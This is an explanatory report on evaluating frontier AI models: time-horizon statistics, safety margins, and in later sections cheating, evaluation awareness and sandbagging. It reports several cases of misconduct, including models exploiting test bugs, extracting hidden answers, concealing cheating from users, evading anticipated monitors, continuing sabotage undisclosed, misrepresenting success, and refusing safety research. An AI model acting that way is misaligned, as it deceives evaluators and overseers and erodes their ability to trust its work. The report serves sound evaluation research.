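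Users also make far more attempts than any evaluator. If a model completes a dangerous task once in a thousand tries, an evaluator who runs the task six times has a 0.6% chance of seeing a success, while a thousand users who each try once have a 63% chance of at least one success between them. Users will also try a much wider variety of prompts and tools, and share what works. The developer can watch for misuse on its own service and ban some of these people, but the safety of the release then depends on that monitoring.

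### How much time a safety margin buys

Since some gap will remain, evaluators need a margin between the measured ability and the level that would worry them. For example, if an evaluator measures a model's time horizon at 5 hours and has decided that 40 hours would be a cause for concern, the margin is three doublings.

METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons had doubled every 130.8 days since 2023. At that rate, three doublings take 392 days, or almost 13 months. If better elicitation would have doubled the measured horizon, the model's real horizon is 10 hours and only two doublings remain, which take 262 days, or 8.6 months. The evaluator then has more than four months less margin than the original measurement implied.

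By November, Kinniment and colleagues were describing the abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly, so METR's January rate may already be too slow. The table adds two faster rates. The 82-day rate assumes that better elicitation would make METR's trend 60% steeper, as more tokens did for AISI's hacking trend.

| Doubling time | Time left with no elicitation gap | Time left if the gap is one doubling |
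|---|---|---|
| 130.8 days (METR's January estimate) | 12.9 months | 8.6 months |
| 107 days (the low end of METR's range) | 10.5 months | 7.0 months |
| 82 days (METR's trend made 60% steeper) | 8.1 months | 5.4 months |

These months are an estimate of when a newer model might reach 40 hours. Once its developer stops training it, the tested model can improve only as people find better ways to use it, so it will not follow the trend. If someone steals its weights, the relevant margin is the fourfold difference between 10 hours and 40.

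The true horizon may be more than double the measured one. If the evaluator had set its token limit as low as AISI's 2.5 million, and the true horizon was seven times the measured one, the model would already have a horizon of 35 hours and the margin would last less than four weeks. Such a large gap is less likely in METR's own measurements, because METR checks whether its agents had enough tokens.

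The horizon is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that systematic errors in the human times could shift the horizon estimates by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is about 1.2 doublings, or five months at METR's January rate. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

Treating each doubling as an equal step is another simplification. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The relationship was steadier for longer tasks, but METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the task suite it used for its January estimate. The step from 20 hours to 40 is therefore an extrapolation. An evaluator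 would do well to test again after three or four months, using the developer's newest model, even if the calculation appears to allow eight.

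## From test runs to a measurement with error bars

An evaluation produces a list of runs, each marked as a success or a failure. The evaluator has to turn this list into a number to compare with a threshold, and then estimate how far off that number could be. For a single task, the number is the share of runs that succeeded. For a suite of tasks, choosing a number is harder, and the best-known option is METR's time horizon.

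### What a few runs can show

When Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the natural estimate of its success rate was 30%. But a model with a true rate of only 7% would do at least that well in about one set of ten attempts out of 40, and a model with a true rate of 65% would do that badly or worse equally often. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 7% to 65%. (If an evaluator calculated such intervals for many different tests, about 95% of them would contain the true value.)

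Ten failures in a row are also weak evidence. A model that succeeds 26% of the time will fail ten independent attempts about once in 20 tries, so an evaluator who sees ten failures can only put the true success rate below about 26%, with 95% confidence. After 300 failures in a row, the limit falls to about 1%. For larger samples, the upper limit on an event's rate after n runs without it is about 3/n.

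Rare faults are even harder to catch. Suppose an agent does something disastrous once in 10,000 runs. An evaluator who runs 1,000 tests has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90). If customers use the agent a million times, the disaster should happen about 100 times. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the evaluator would need about 30,000 runs. At $10 each, the average AISI paid for a long hacking run, these would cost $300,000, and someone would still have to check them all.

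*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) learns more from a limited number of tests by estimating the probability that a query will produce a dangerous response, rather than recording only whether it did. The estimate comes either from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words or from sampling many responses. In a single pass-or-fail trial, a query with a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a dangerous response may look as safe as one with a one-in-a-billion chance.

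Jones and colleagues then looked at the riskiest queries in each sample. They used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The highest probability in a sample rose predictably as the sample grew, so they could fit the trend on a small set of queries and extend it to a much larger one. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, for behaviours including helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and seeking power.

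The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the evaluator, an assumption that fails if attackers search for the worst possible prompt. The method is also expensive to apply to agents, because sampling hundreds of complete runs of a long task costs far more than sampling hundreds of short answers.

### From success rates to a time horizon

A model's average score on a suite depends heavily on how many easy tasks the suite contains. The time horizon reduces this problem by expressing ability as a task length. Once METR has the human completion times, it runs the model on each task, typically eight times. It then fits a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from near 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

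The formula, from Kwa and colleagues, is:

p = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- p is the predicted probability that the model succeeds at the task.
- t is the length of the task, taken from METR's human baselines or, where it has no usable ones, from an estimate.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is exactly 50%.
- β is the slope, which describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
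- log₂ is the logarithm to base 2, which counts doublings. Going from one hour to two is the same size of step as going from ten hours to twenty.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and e is the constant 2.718.

METR knows t and the success rates, and searches for the h and β that make those success rates most likely. The fit gives less weight to tasks from large families, since 16 variations on one problem are not 16 independent pieces of evidence (METR, 2026). Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

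METR originally estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two figures are enough to reconstruct the model's curve.

1. The first length is 10.7 times the second, which is 3.42 doublings.
2. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one. For σ(x) to equal 0.8, x must be the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.386.
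3. The slope β is therefore 1.386 divided by 3.42, or about 0.405 per doubling.
4. A 16-hour task lasts 960 minutes, which is 1.73 doublings beyond the horizon. Multiplying −1.73 by 0.405 gives −0.70, and σ(−0.70) is 0.33.

Opus 4.5 should therefore succeed at about a third of 16-hour tasks. A slope of 0.405 means that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. The odds are even at the horizon and two to three (a 40% chance) at twice the horizon. The same curve gives these predictions for other lengths:

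| Length of task for a skilled person | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 206 hours | 10% |

The last row is pure extrapolation, because METR had no tasks longer than about 30 hours. But the table shows how much the horizon depends on the chosen success rate. A threat that allows many attempts calls for a lower rate than one that allows a single attempt, so evaluators should report horizons at other success rates as well as at 50%.

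### Where the uncertainty comes from

METR's original 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 50 minutes to 21 hours 8 minutes. METR thought the upper end was probably noise from having too little data. When it enlarged the suite in January 2026, the estimate rose to 5 hours 20 minutes and the interval narrowed to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes.

METR calculates these intervals with a bootstrap. It draws task families at random from its suite, with some drawn more than once and others left out, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It fits the curve again to the resampled data and repeats this many times. The spread of the estimates indicates how different the result might have been with another set of similar tasks.

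Most of the uncertainty in these intervals comes from METR's choice of tasks. That choice affects models that attempt the same tasks in largely similar ways, so one model may be clearly better than another even when their intervals overlap. Running each task 50 times instead of eight would not narrow the intervals much, because the tasks would be the same.

The intervals widened again with Claude Opus 4.6. METR first estimated the model's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval of 6 to 98 hours, as Aigazine reported. It then found that its fitting software mistakenly penalised steep slopes, which made every curve too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models by as much as a fifth. The corrected estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

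The upper limit is so high because few tasks were hard enough for Opus 4.6 to fail consistently. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the suite had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

METR also checked how far the result depended on its methods by changing one thing at a time and fitting the curve again.

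| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected standard method | 12 hours |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The second row is the strangest, because counting more of the model's runs as successes lowers its 50% horizon. A steep logistic curve implies that a strong model almost never fails a one-minute task, so a few silly mistakes on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve also stays higher for long tasks, which moves the 50% point to the right. When those mistakes are counted as successes, the curve can be steep again, and the 80% horizon nearly doubles to more than two hours.

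The third row concerns the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its staff's estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, just as the highest scorers in an exam were probably a little lucky. To correct for this, METR added extra noise to the times, measured how much the horizon grew, and projected that relationship back to zero noise. The projection is very rough, and METR could not rule out any correction from zero to 60%.

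Removing the public tasks had such a large effect mainly because Opus 4.6 did extremely well on the five RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The drop probably shows that a few tasks can move a horizon by several hours.

Some corrections raise the estimate. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failed human attempts that METR leaves out, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%.

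A different curve would change the results too. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple curve where an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. The 80% horizon would then always be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was a quarter (15 minutes against 59), which is fairly close. For Opus 4.5, the half-life curve would give an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times METR's 27.

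METR tried about a dozen curves on Opus 4.6, and the estimates from the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 at the 50% level and two at the 80% level. To see which curve was best, METR removed one family of tasks at a time and used the rest to predict the missing results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. Drew Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this in their own reanalysis, then improved on it by letting task difficulty depend more flexibly on human time.

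METR estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview to be "at least" 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. "At least" is appropriate because the result is at the edge of what the tasks can measure. A developer claiming that a model is too weak to be dangerous needs the upper limit of the interval to fall below the dangerous level. If that level were 40 hours, as in the earlier example of a safety margin, METR's result would not support the claim, even though the 16-hour estimate is less than half that level.

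### How fast horizons grow

To measure the trend, METR plots the best models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported a doubling time of around seven months over the previous six years.

The estimated doubling time of the time horizon depends on the starting date. In January 2026, METR estimated 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. Over a year, these rates would multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17 respectively. Anyone who uses the trend to decide when to test next should say which period they used and why. A more recent period is probably a better guide, but it contains fewer models.

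The trend is still more reliable than any single horizon. An error that doubles every horizon moves the whole line up without changing its slope, which is why ErnestScribbler's variations barely changed the doubling time. But he could not test one bias that might change it. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks would look too short, and the error would understate newer models' horizons more than older models'.

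Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in several other measures of AI ability. The acceleration apparently began with the release in 2024 of reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI cautioned that the measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can use those checks to train models. Progress may have been slower where answers are harder to check.

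### Criticisms of the time horizon

A five-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work unattended for five hours, because METR does not count how long the model takes. It also does not mean that the model can do half of all five-hour jobs, because many of them are unlike the tasks in the suite.

Some critics doubt that human time measures difficulty for an AI at all. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* points out that AI struggles with some spatial puzzles that people solve quickly, but quickly does some work that would take people an extremely long time. METR agrees that human time is "a very imperfect proxy" for difficulty. It considers this problem and the choice of tasks more serious than the statistical problems. METR has kept the measure because hours of work are easy to understand and allow comparisons between models with very different abilities.

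Time horizons can be misread as measures of difficulty. The newsletter Understanding AI divided GPT-5's horizon of about three hours by GPT-2's two seconds and wrote that GPT-5 could do tasks 5,400 times "harder", with the word in quotation marks. The ratio is correct for time but not necessarily for difficulty. In Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a model whose horizon rose from 4 minutes to 15 may have improved very little.

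*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* extends this objection to every measure of AI ability. On a temperature scale, one more degree always means the same amount hotter. No benchmark, rating or index of AI has this property, so the shape of a curve on a chart may partly reflect how people built the scale. Exponential growth in task length therefore does not establish exponential growth in ability. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and METR estimates each horizon without using release dates.

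This objection matters less for an evaluator than for a forecaster. To apply a 40-hour threshold, the evaluator needs to know only whether the model is above or below it, and whether 40-hour tasks are closely related to the danger.

Cotra raised a different problem with very long tasks. A team can split most month-long projects into parts, although five people can't usefully share the debugging of one fault. A year-long project may therefore be mostly a collection of shorter ones, just as a hundred-question arithmetic test is a hundred short tasks. If so, agents that reliably handle 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any size by dividing up the work, and the horizon would stop being meaningful. Cotra thought this would probably not fully work, because breaking up a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by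 how long a large team would need.

The most practical criticism compares horizons with results inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used published data on how agents perform on the work that staff at OpenAI and Google give them. He estimated that METR's trend implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work (roughly 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (roughly 9 minutes). When he based the comparison on the models the companies were using, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

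These ratios exaggerate the conflict somewhat. Naam derived the 26.7-hour figure from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks; METR did not measure it. He acknowledges objections that the index may be the wrong basis and that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. Using the 80% level also makes the gap look dramatic, because success on varied work falls so gradually as tasks get longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, which is compatible with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes.

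Still, two or three hours is far less than the same generation of models achieves on METR's tasks. Naam attributes the gap to the reliance on tasks that a computer can mark, and says METR understands the problem and is trying to fix it.

### METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published Kinniment and colleagues' new measurements of public models. The update used longer and more open-ended tasks and introduced a second statistical measure, MCI, alongside the time horizon.

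The rapid growth continued on work a computer can check. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. In March 2025, METR predicted that in under five years agents would do a large share of software tasks that take people days or weeks. That prediction now looks too slow, at least for well-specified tasks.

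The models did much worse when the work required judgement. In one task, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the proposals. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Models made some progress even at designing evaluations. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Perhaps the bar was competence rather than usefulness to METR, which would explain how the newer models could clear it without producing one useful proposal.

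Epoch AI found a similar weakness with different tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

People disagree about whether judgement is improving more slowly than coding because developers find it harder to train, or is following the same path a year or two behind. The change in METR's ratings of evaluation design fits either explanation. Matt Putz, a researcher who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Human scorers are slow and can disagree, so an evaluator will usually have only a small sample of results and an uncertain estimate.

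As of late 2026, the weak results are some evidence against the threats that depend most on judgement, such as automated AI research and rogue replication. They are much less reassuring about hacking, where agents can check their own work.

For its newest pre-release tests, METR has relied less on horizons and more on comparisons between models. It judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", and said this was mainly because of the model's performance on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and information from Anthropic. Such a comparison avoids the risk of misreading an upper limit, but it doesn't give a number to compare with a threshold. METR's intervals also don't cover every kind of error. They are calculated as if each success were genuine, and GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated horizon depended on how METR counted the runs in which the model had cheated.

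## Cheating, awareness of being tested and deliberate underperformance

Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, and deliberate underperformance makes it look less capable. A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it would in real use. An evaluator who looks only at scores will probably miss all three.

### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model, on its suite of software tasks and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same scaffold (METR, 2026). METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out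 the expected answer.

An evaluator has to decide how to count runs in which the model cheats. Suppose a model makes six attempts at a long task. One succeeds without cheating, two fail and three involve cheating. The success rate is 17% if the evaluator counts the cheating runs as failures, 33% if it drops them and 67% if it counts them as successes. METR made the same comparison for its whole task suite.

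| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest estimate would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest estimate is about 24 times as long as the lowest. At the growth rate METR estimated in January, models would need about 20 months to progress from the lowest to the highest.

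METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheats as failures is a fair measure of what the model achieved, but it can understate ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to complete the task without cheating. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, and produces a figure far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

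Dropping the cheating runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The remaining runs are also probably not a fair sample. In its work on the Frontier Risk Report, METR found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish hard tasks, or to appear to finish them. If models cheat most where honest success is least likely, dropping the cheating runs removes many that would otherwise have failed.

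METR therefore based its judgement on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. It did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

This conclusion is plausible, but a trend cannot show whether a particular model departs from it, so the conclusion depends heavily on OpenAI's scores. Cheating can distort those scores too. In one of OpenAI's research benchmarks, an AI judge looks for invalid strategies, such as training on the test data, and gives any run that used them a score of zero. This protects against inflated results, but like METR's standard method, it may understate what the model could have done without cheating.

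A better remedy would be to close each loophole and run the task again, though this takes time and the model may find another. How a cheat should be counted also depends on the threat being evaluated. A fabricated research result is no use for automating AI research, but a model that breaks into the scoring software has shown some skill at hacking.

### Why cheating rates differ

AISI also tested Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples in AISI's hacking tests, compared with 15% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. AISI could read the full chain of thought for Sol but not for GPT-5.5, so it may have missed some of GPT-5.5's cheating and underestimated the drop.

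METR's record rate and AISI's falling one are compatible, because a cheating rate depends on the tasks as well as the model. METR believes the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the instructions also affect it. OpenAI suspects Sol's behaviour comes partly from training intended to make it more persistent, and has seen stronger effects when a prompt emphasises persistence. This complicates elicitation, because evaluators have good reason to tell a model not to give up when they want to see its full ability, but the same instruction may encourage it to cheat.

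One of the simplest ways to catch cheating is to set an impossible task, since any reported success must be false. In AISI's ImpossibleMLEBench, models must reach unattainable scores on machine learning problems. In its reasoning, Sol often described its own strategy as cheating, but it then played this down or left it out of its message to the user. In some cases it seemed to expect monitoring, and took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid the checks it anticipated. An evaluator who read only the final messages would have missed much of this.

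In another impossible task, this one involving hacking, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at AISI. This was far milder than the incident in July, when an OpenAI model attacked the company Hugging Face, but it shows that an agent can act outside the test when it cheats.

Rates measured on impossible tasks are a poor guide to everyday use, because such tasks put a model under unusual pressure. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it could not convert. These figures are not directly comparable with AISI's 12%, because Zhang counted only severe cases and the agents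 were doing different work. At a 2% rate, a million sessions would still include about 20,000 in which an agent severely misrepresented its success.

### Recognising a test

Sometimes a model cheats because it has recognised the test. The BrowseComp benchmark measures how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified the benchmark and decrypted its answers.

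Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has grown with capability. OpenAI, citing Needham et al. (2025), noted that more capable models appear to be more aware of their situation. According to SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, OpenAI had reported by December 2026 that each new generation of its models showed more evaluation awareness. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest example, gave more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which was already highly aware. A model may therefore recognize a test that its predecessor did not, so an evaluator cannot assume that a change in score between them reflects a change in the model's character.

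Evaluators usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. Using this method, Apollo Research found remarks about alignment tests in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that this was not clearly an improvement, because Sol might have recognised fewer tests or might only have mentioned them less.

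OpenAI's own measurement went in the opposite direction. OpenAI had another model check Sol's reasoning for "metagaming", meaning thoughts about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. On a set of evaluation tasks, Sol did this slightly more than GPT-5.5. The two results are compatible because a model can think about how a program will score its code without suspecting that anyone is testing its alignment. But an evaluator who saw only one result could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether awareness was rising.

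### Why silence proves little

A model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. AISI measured how well Sol could solve mathematics problems without written reasoning, and estimated its time horizon at 3.6 minutes, up from 2.3 for GPT-5.5. Noticing that a scenario looks artificial presumably requires less thought than solving a mathematics problem that takes a person three minutes.

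METR found that the most advanced models at four companies in early 2026 relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks. A model would therefore probably have to write down some of its reasoning to deceive an evaluator over many steps. It could more easily recognize a test without writing that down, so a transcript that shows no sign of either is better evidence against an elaborate scheme than against awareness of being tested.

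Even this evidence may become less reliable if models get better at controlling their reasoning. OpenAI tests how well a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, Sol succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. AISI found no sign that this ability had made monitoring of Sol's reasoning invalid. But according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI later found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests.

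Evaluators with enough access can examine a model's internal activity. For its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading this activity review each transcript. A judge model then scored, from 1 to 10, how far the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models.

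These readouts can detect awareness that does not appear in the model's output, but they depend on the investigator and the judge interpreting the internal activity correctly. cheema objects that Anthropic published how common awareness was but gave little or no estimate of how it changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Without the direction and size of the effect, a reader does not know how much to discount the alignment results, if at all.

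Researchers can estimate the effect by interfering with the model. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes one such experiment, from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being in a test less often and misbehaved more. Some of its good behaviour in tests therefore seems to have depended on recognising them. Suppressing the features might also have disturbed the model in other ways, so the experiment does not show exactly how Sonnet 4.5 would behave in a situation it believed was real.

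### Getting the purpose of the test wrong

A model that recognises a test may behave worse in it, not better as one would expect. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared agents' decisions in one kind of safety test with similar decisions in real use. In the tests, agents on long tasks came across warnings, restrictions or other obstacles and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken idea of what the test was for.

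Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the models were told about the test. Telling them that it was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective raised success substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it. According to SEIKOURI, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when told that the test checked whether it respected warnings, but only 18% of the time when told that the test concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Perhaps a model looking out for planted instructions dismisses a genuine warning as one of them.

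A difference of 74 percentage points is far larger than most differences between models. Neither figure is obviously the model's true rate of good behaviour, because in real use nobody tells an agent what its response to a warning is meant to show.

An informal experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 seems at first to conflict with this finding. The test was a honeypot, a situation that tempts the model to cheat. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding a line saying the environment was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%.

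However, the added line both announces a test and mentions behaviour, which strongly hints at the objective, and OpenAI's experiment suggests that the objective matters most. The models and tasks were also different, and peralice calls the work very tentative. An easy check would be to compare that line with one that mentions a benchmark but not what it measures.

Evaluators can learn from these mistakes by recording what a model thinks a test is for. Apollo found that in one of its sandbagging assessments, Sol was completely wrong about the purpose in roughly 70% of samples. Good behaviour in those samples is weak evidence of how Sol would behave if it understood the situation. The evaluator can report such samples separately or rewrite the scenario.

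### Making tests more realistic

Evaluators can respond to this awareness by making tests harder to distinguish from real use. AISI built a scaffold for sabotage tests it published in April 2026, meant to be more realistic than the basic version of Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated runs from AISI's scaffold as less like an evaluation 74% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

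OpenAI instead bases its simulations on real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that takes past conversations, with identifying details removed, and has the new model write the next reply. Coding agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and other systems, so OpenAI has another model imitate the tools. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real run from a pair, the model chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a perfect imitation. OpenAI found very little metagaming in these simulations.

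This is probably the most promising remedy for common forms of misbehaviour, but it is less useful for catastrophic risk because past conversations contain few situations in which a model could do enormous damage. Outside evaluators also do not have the conversations, so they would have to rely on the developer to run the simulation or provide the data. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats simulation as one method alongside fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing.

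*Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) proposes the opposite, making real use look more like a test. A model with hidden bad aims might wait to act on them until it was sure that its actions had real effects, and this approach would give it fewer chances to be sure. That might make such a model safer in use, but it would not help an evaluator find out whether the model had those aims.

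It is also hard to know whether a test is realistic enough. A model's assessment of a scenario, its written remarks and its internal activity are all indirect signs. Checking whether any of them predicts real behaviour requires data from real use, which a pre-deployment evaluator does not yet have for the new model.

### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. It differs from an open refusal, which is visible in the transcript, and from an honest failure, in which the model tries and falls short. It would most weaken the argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities (an inability argument), since a model that hid those abilities would get the same score as one that lacked them.

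Apollo gave GPT-5.6 Sol an incentive to answer questions incorrectly, as it had with GPT-5.5, and again found no drop in accuracy. This is useful evidence about that incentive, but a model might underperform if given a different one.

AISI also tests whether AI research agents deliberately do safety work badly. In its tests from April 2026, it found no sabotage by Claude Opus 4.5 Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 or GPT-5. Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to take part in safety research that they described as inappropriate or concerning, such as work that would reduce models' autonomy. A refusal can delay the work, but the researchers know that the model has not done it.

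AISI later found no confirmed sabotage and no refusals by GPT-5.6 Sol. It also placed Sol in the middle of runs in which sabotage had already begun. Sol actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of them, the same rate as GPT-5.5 and half the rate of GPT-5.4. In 76% of those cases, it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but did not disclose it to the user.

Sol showed awareness of the evaluation in 3.2% of the ordinary runs and 9% of those that began with sabotage. AISI took the results as initial evidence against a strong tendency towards explicit sabotage, but warned that this awareness and the small range of scenarios limited the evidence. This assessment seems right. A 1% rate of sabotage is low for a model placed in an already compromised situation, but a company running thousands of research agents could still encounter it regularly.

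Evaluators can look for hidden ability by comparing a model's scores on related tasks. If it does well on difficult problems but fails easier ones that need the same skills, the evaluator should find out why. A drop in scores between model generations is another warning sign. Mowshowitz noticed that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests, and worried that sandbagging might be the reason. But chance or a change in training or refusals can also cause a small drop, so this kind of comparison can only identify results that need investigation.

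Further training is a stronger check. The experiments with password-locked models showed that a few good demonstrations can recover a hidden ability. The evaluator must then work out whether the training recovered an old ability or taught a new one. A large improvement after very little training suggests that the ability was already there, especially if a comparable model improves much more slowly on the same examples.

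Internal measurements can reveal whether a model treats a situation as a test, or represents an answer as false while giving it, without relying on what the model writes. But they require deep access to the model, and a suspicious signal may have an innocent cause. For example, a model can recognise a test and still try its hardest. The evaluator has more reason for concern if the signal appears alongside an unexpectedly low score that rises quickly with training.

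Reports of real sandbagging have begun to appear. Brazilek and Ornament cite recent results in which models showed less ability on tests that seemed to be about safety than on tests that seemed to be about capability. The source they link to concerns OpenAI's Astra. If the finding holds up, this pattern would mislead evaluators of dangerous capabilities. Before attributing it to sandbagging, evaluators would need to rule out that the safety tasks were harder or that the model had trained less on that kind of work.

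### When misbehaviour is reassuring

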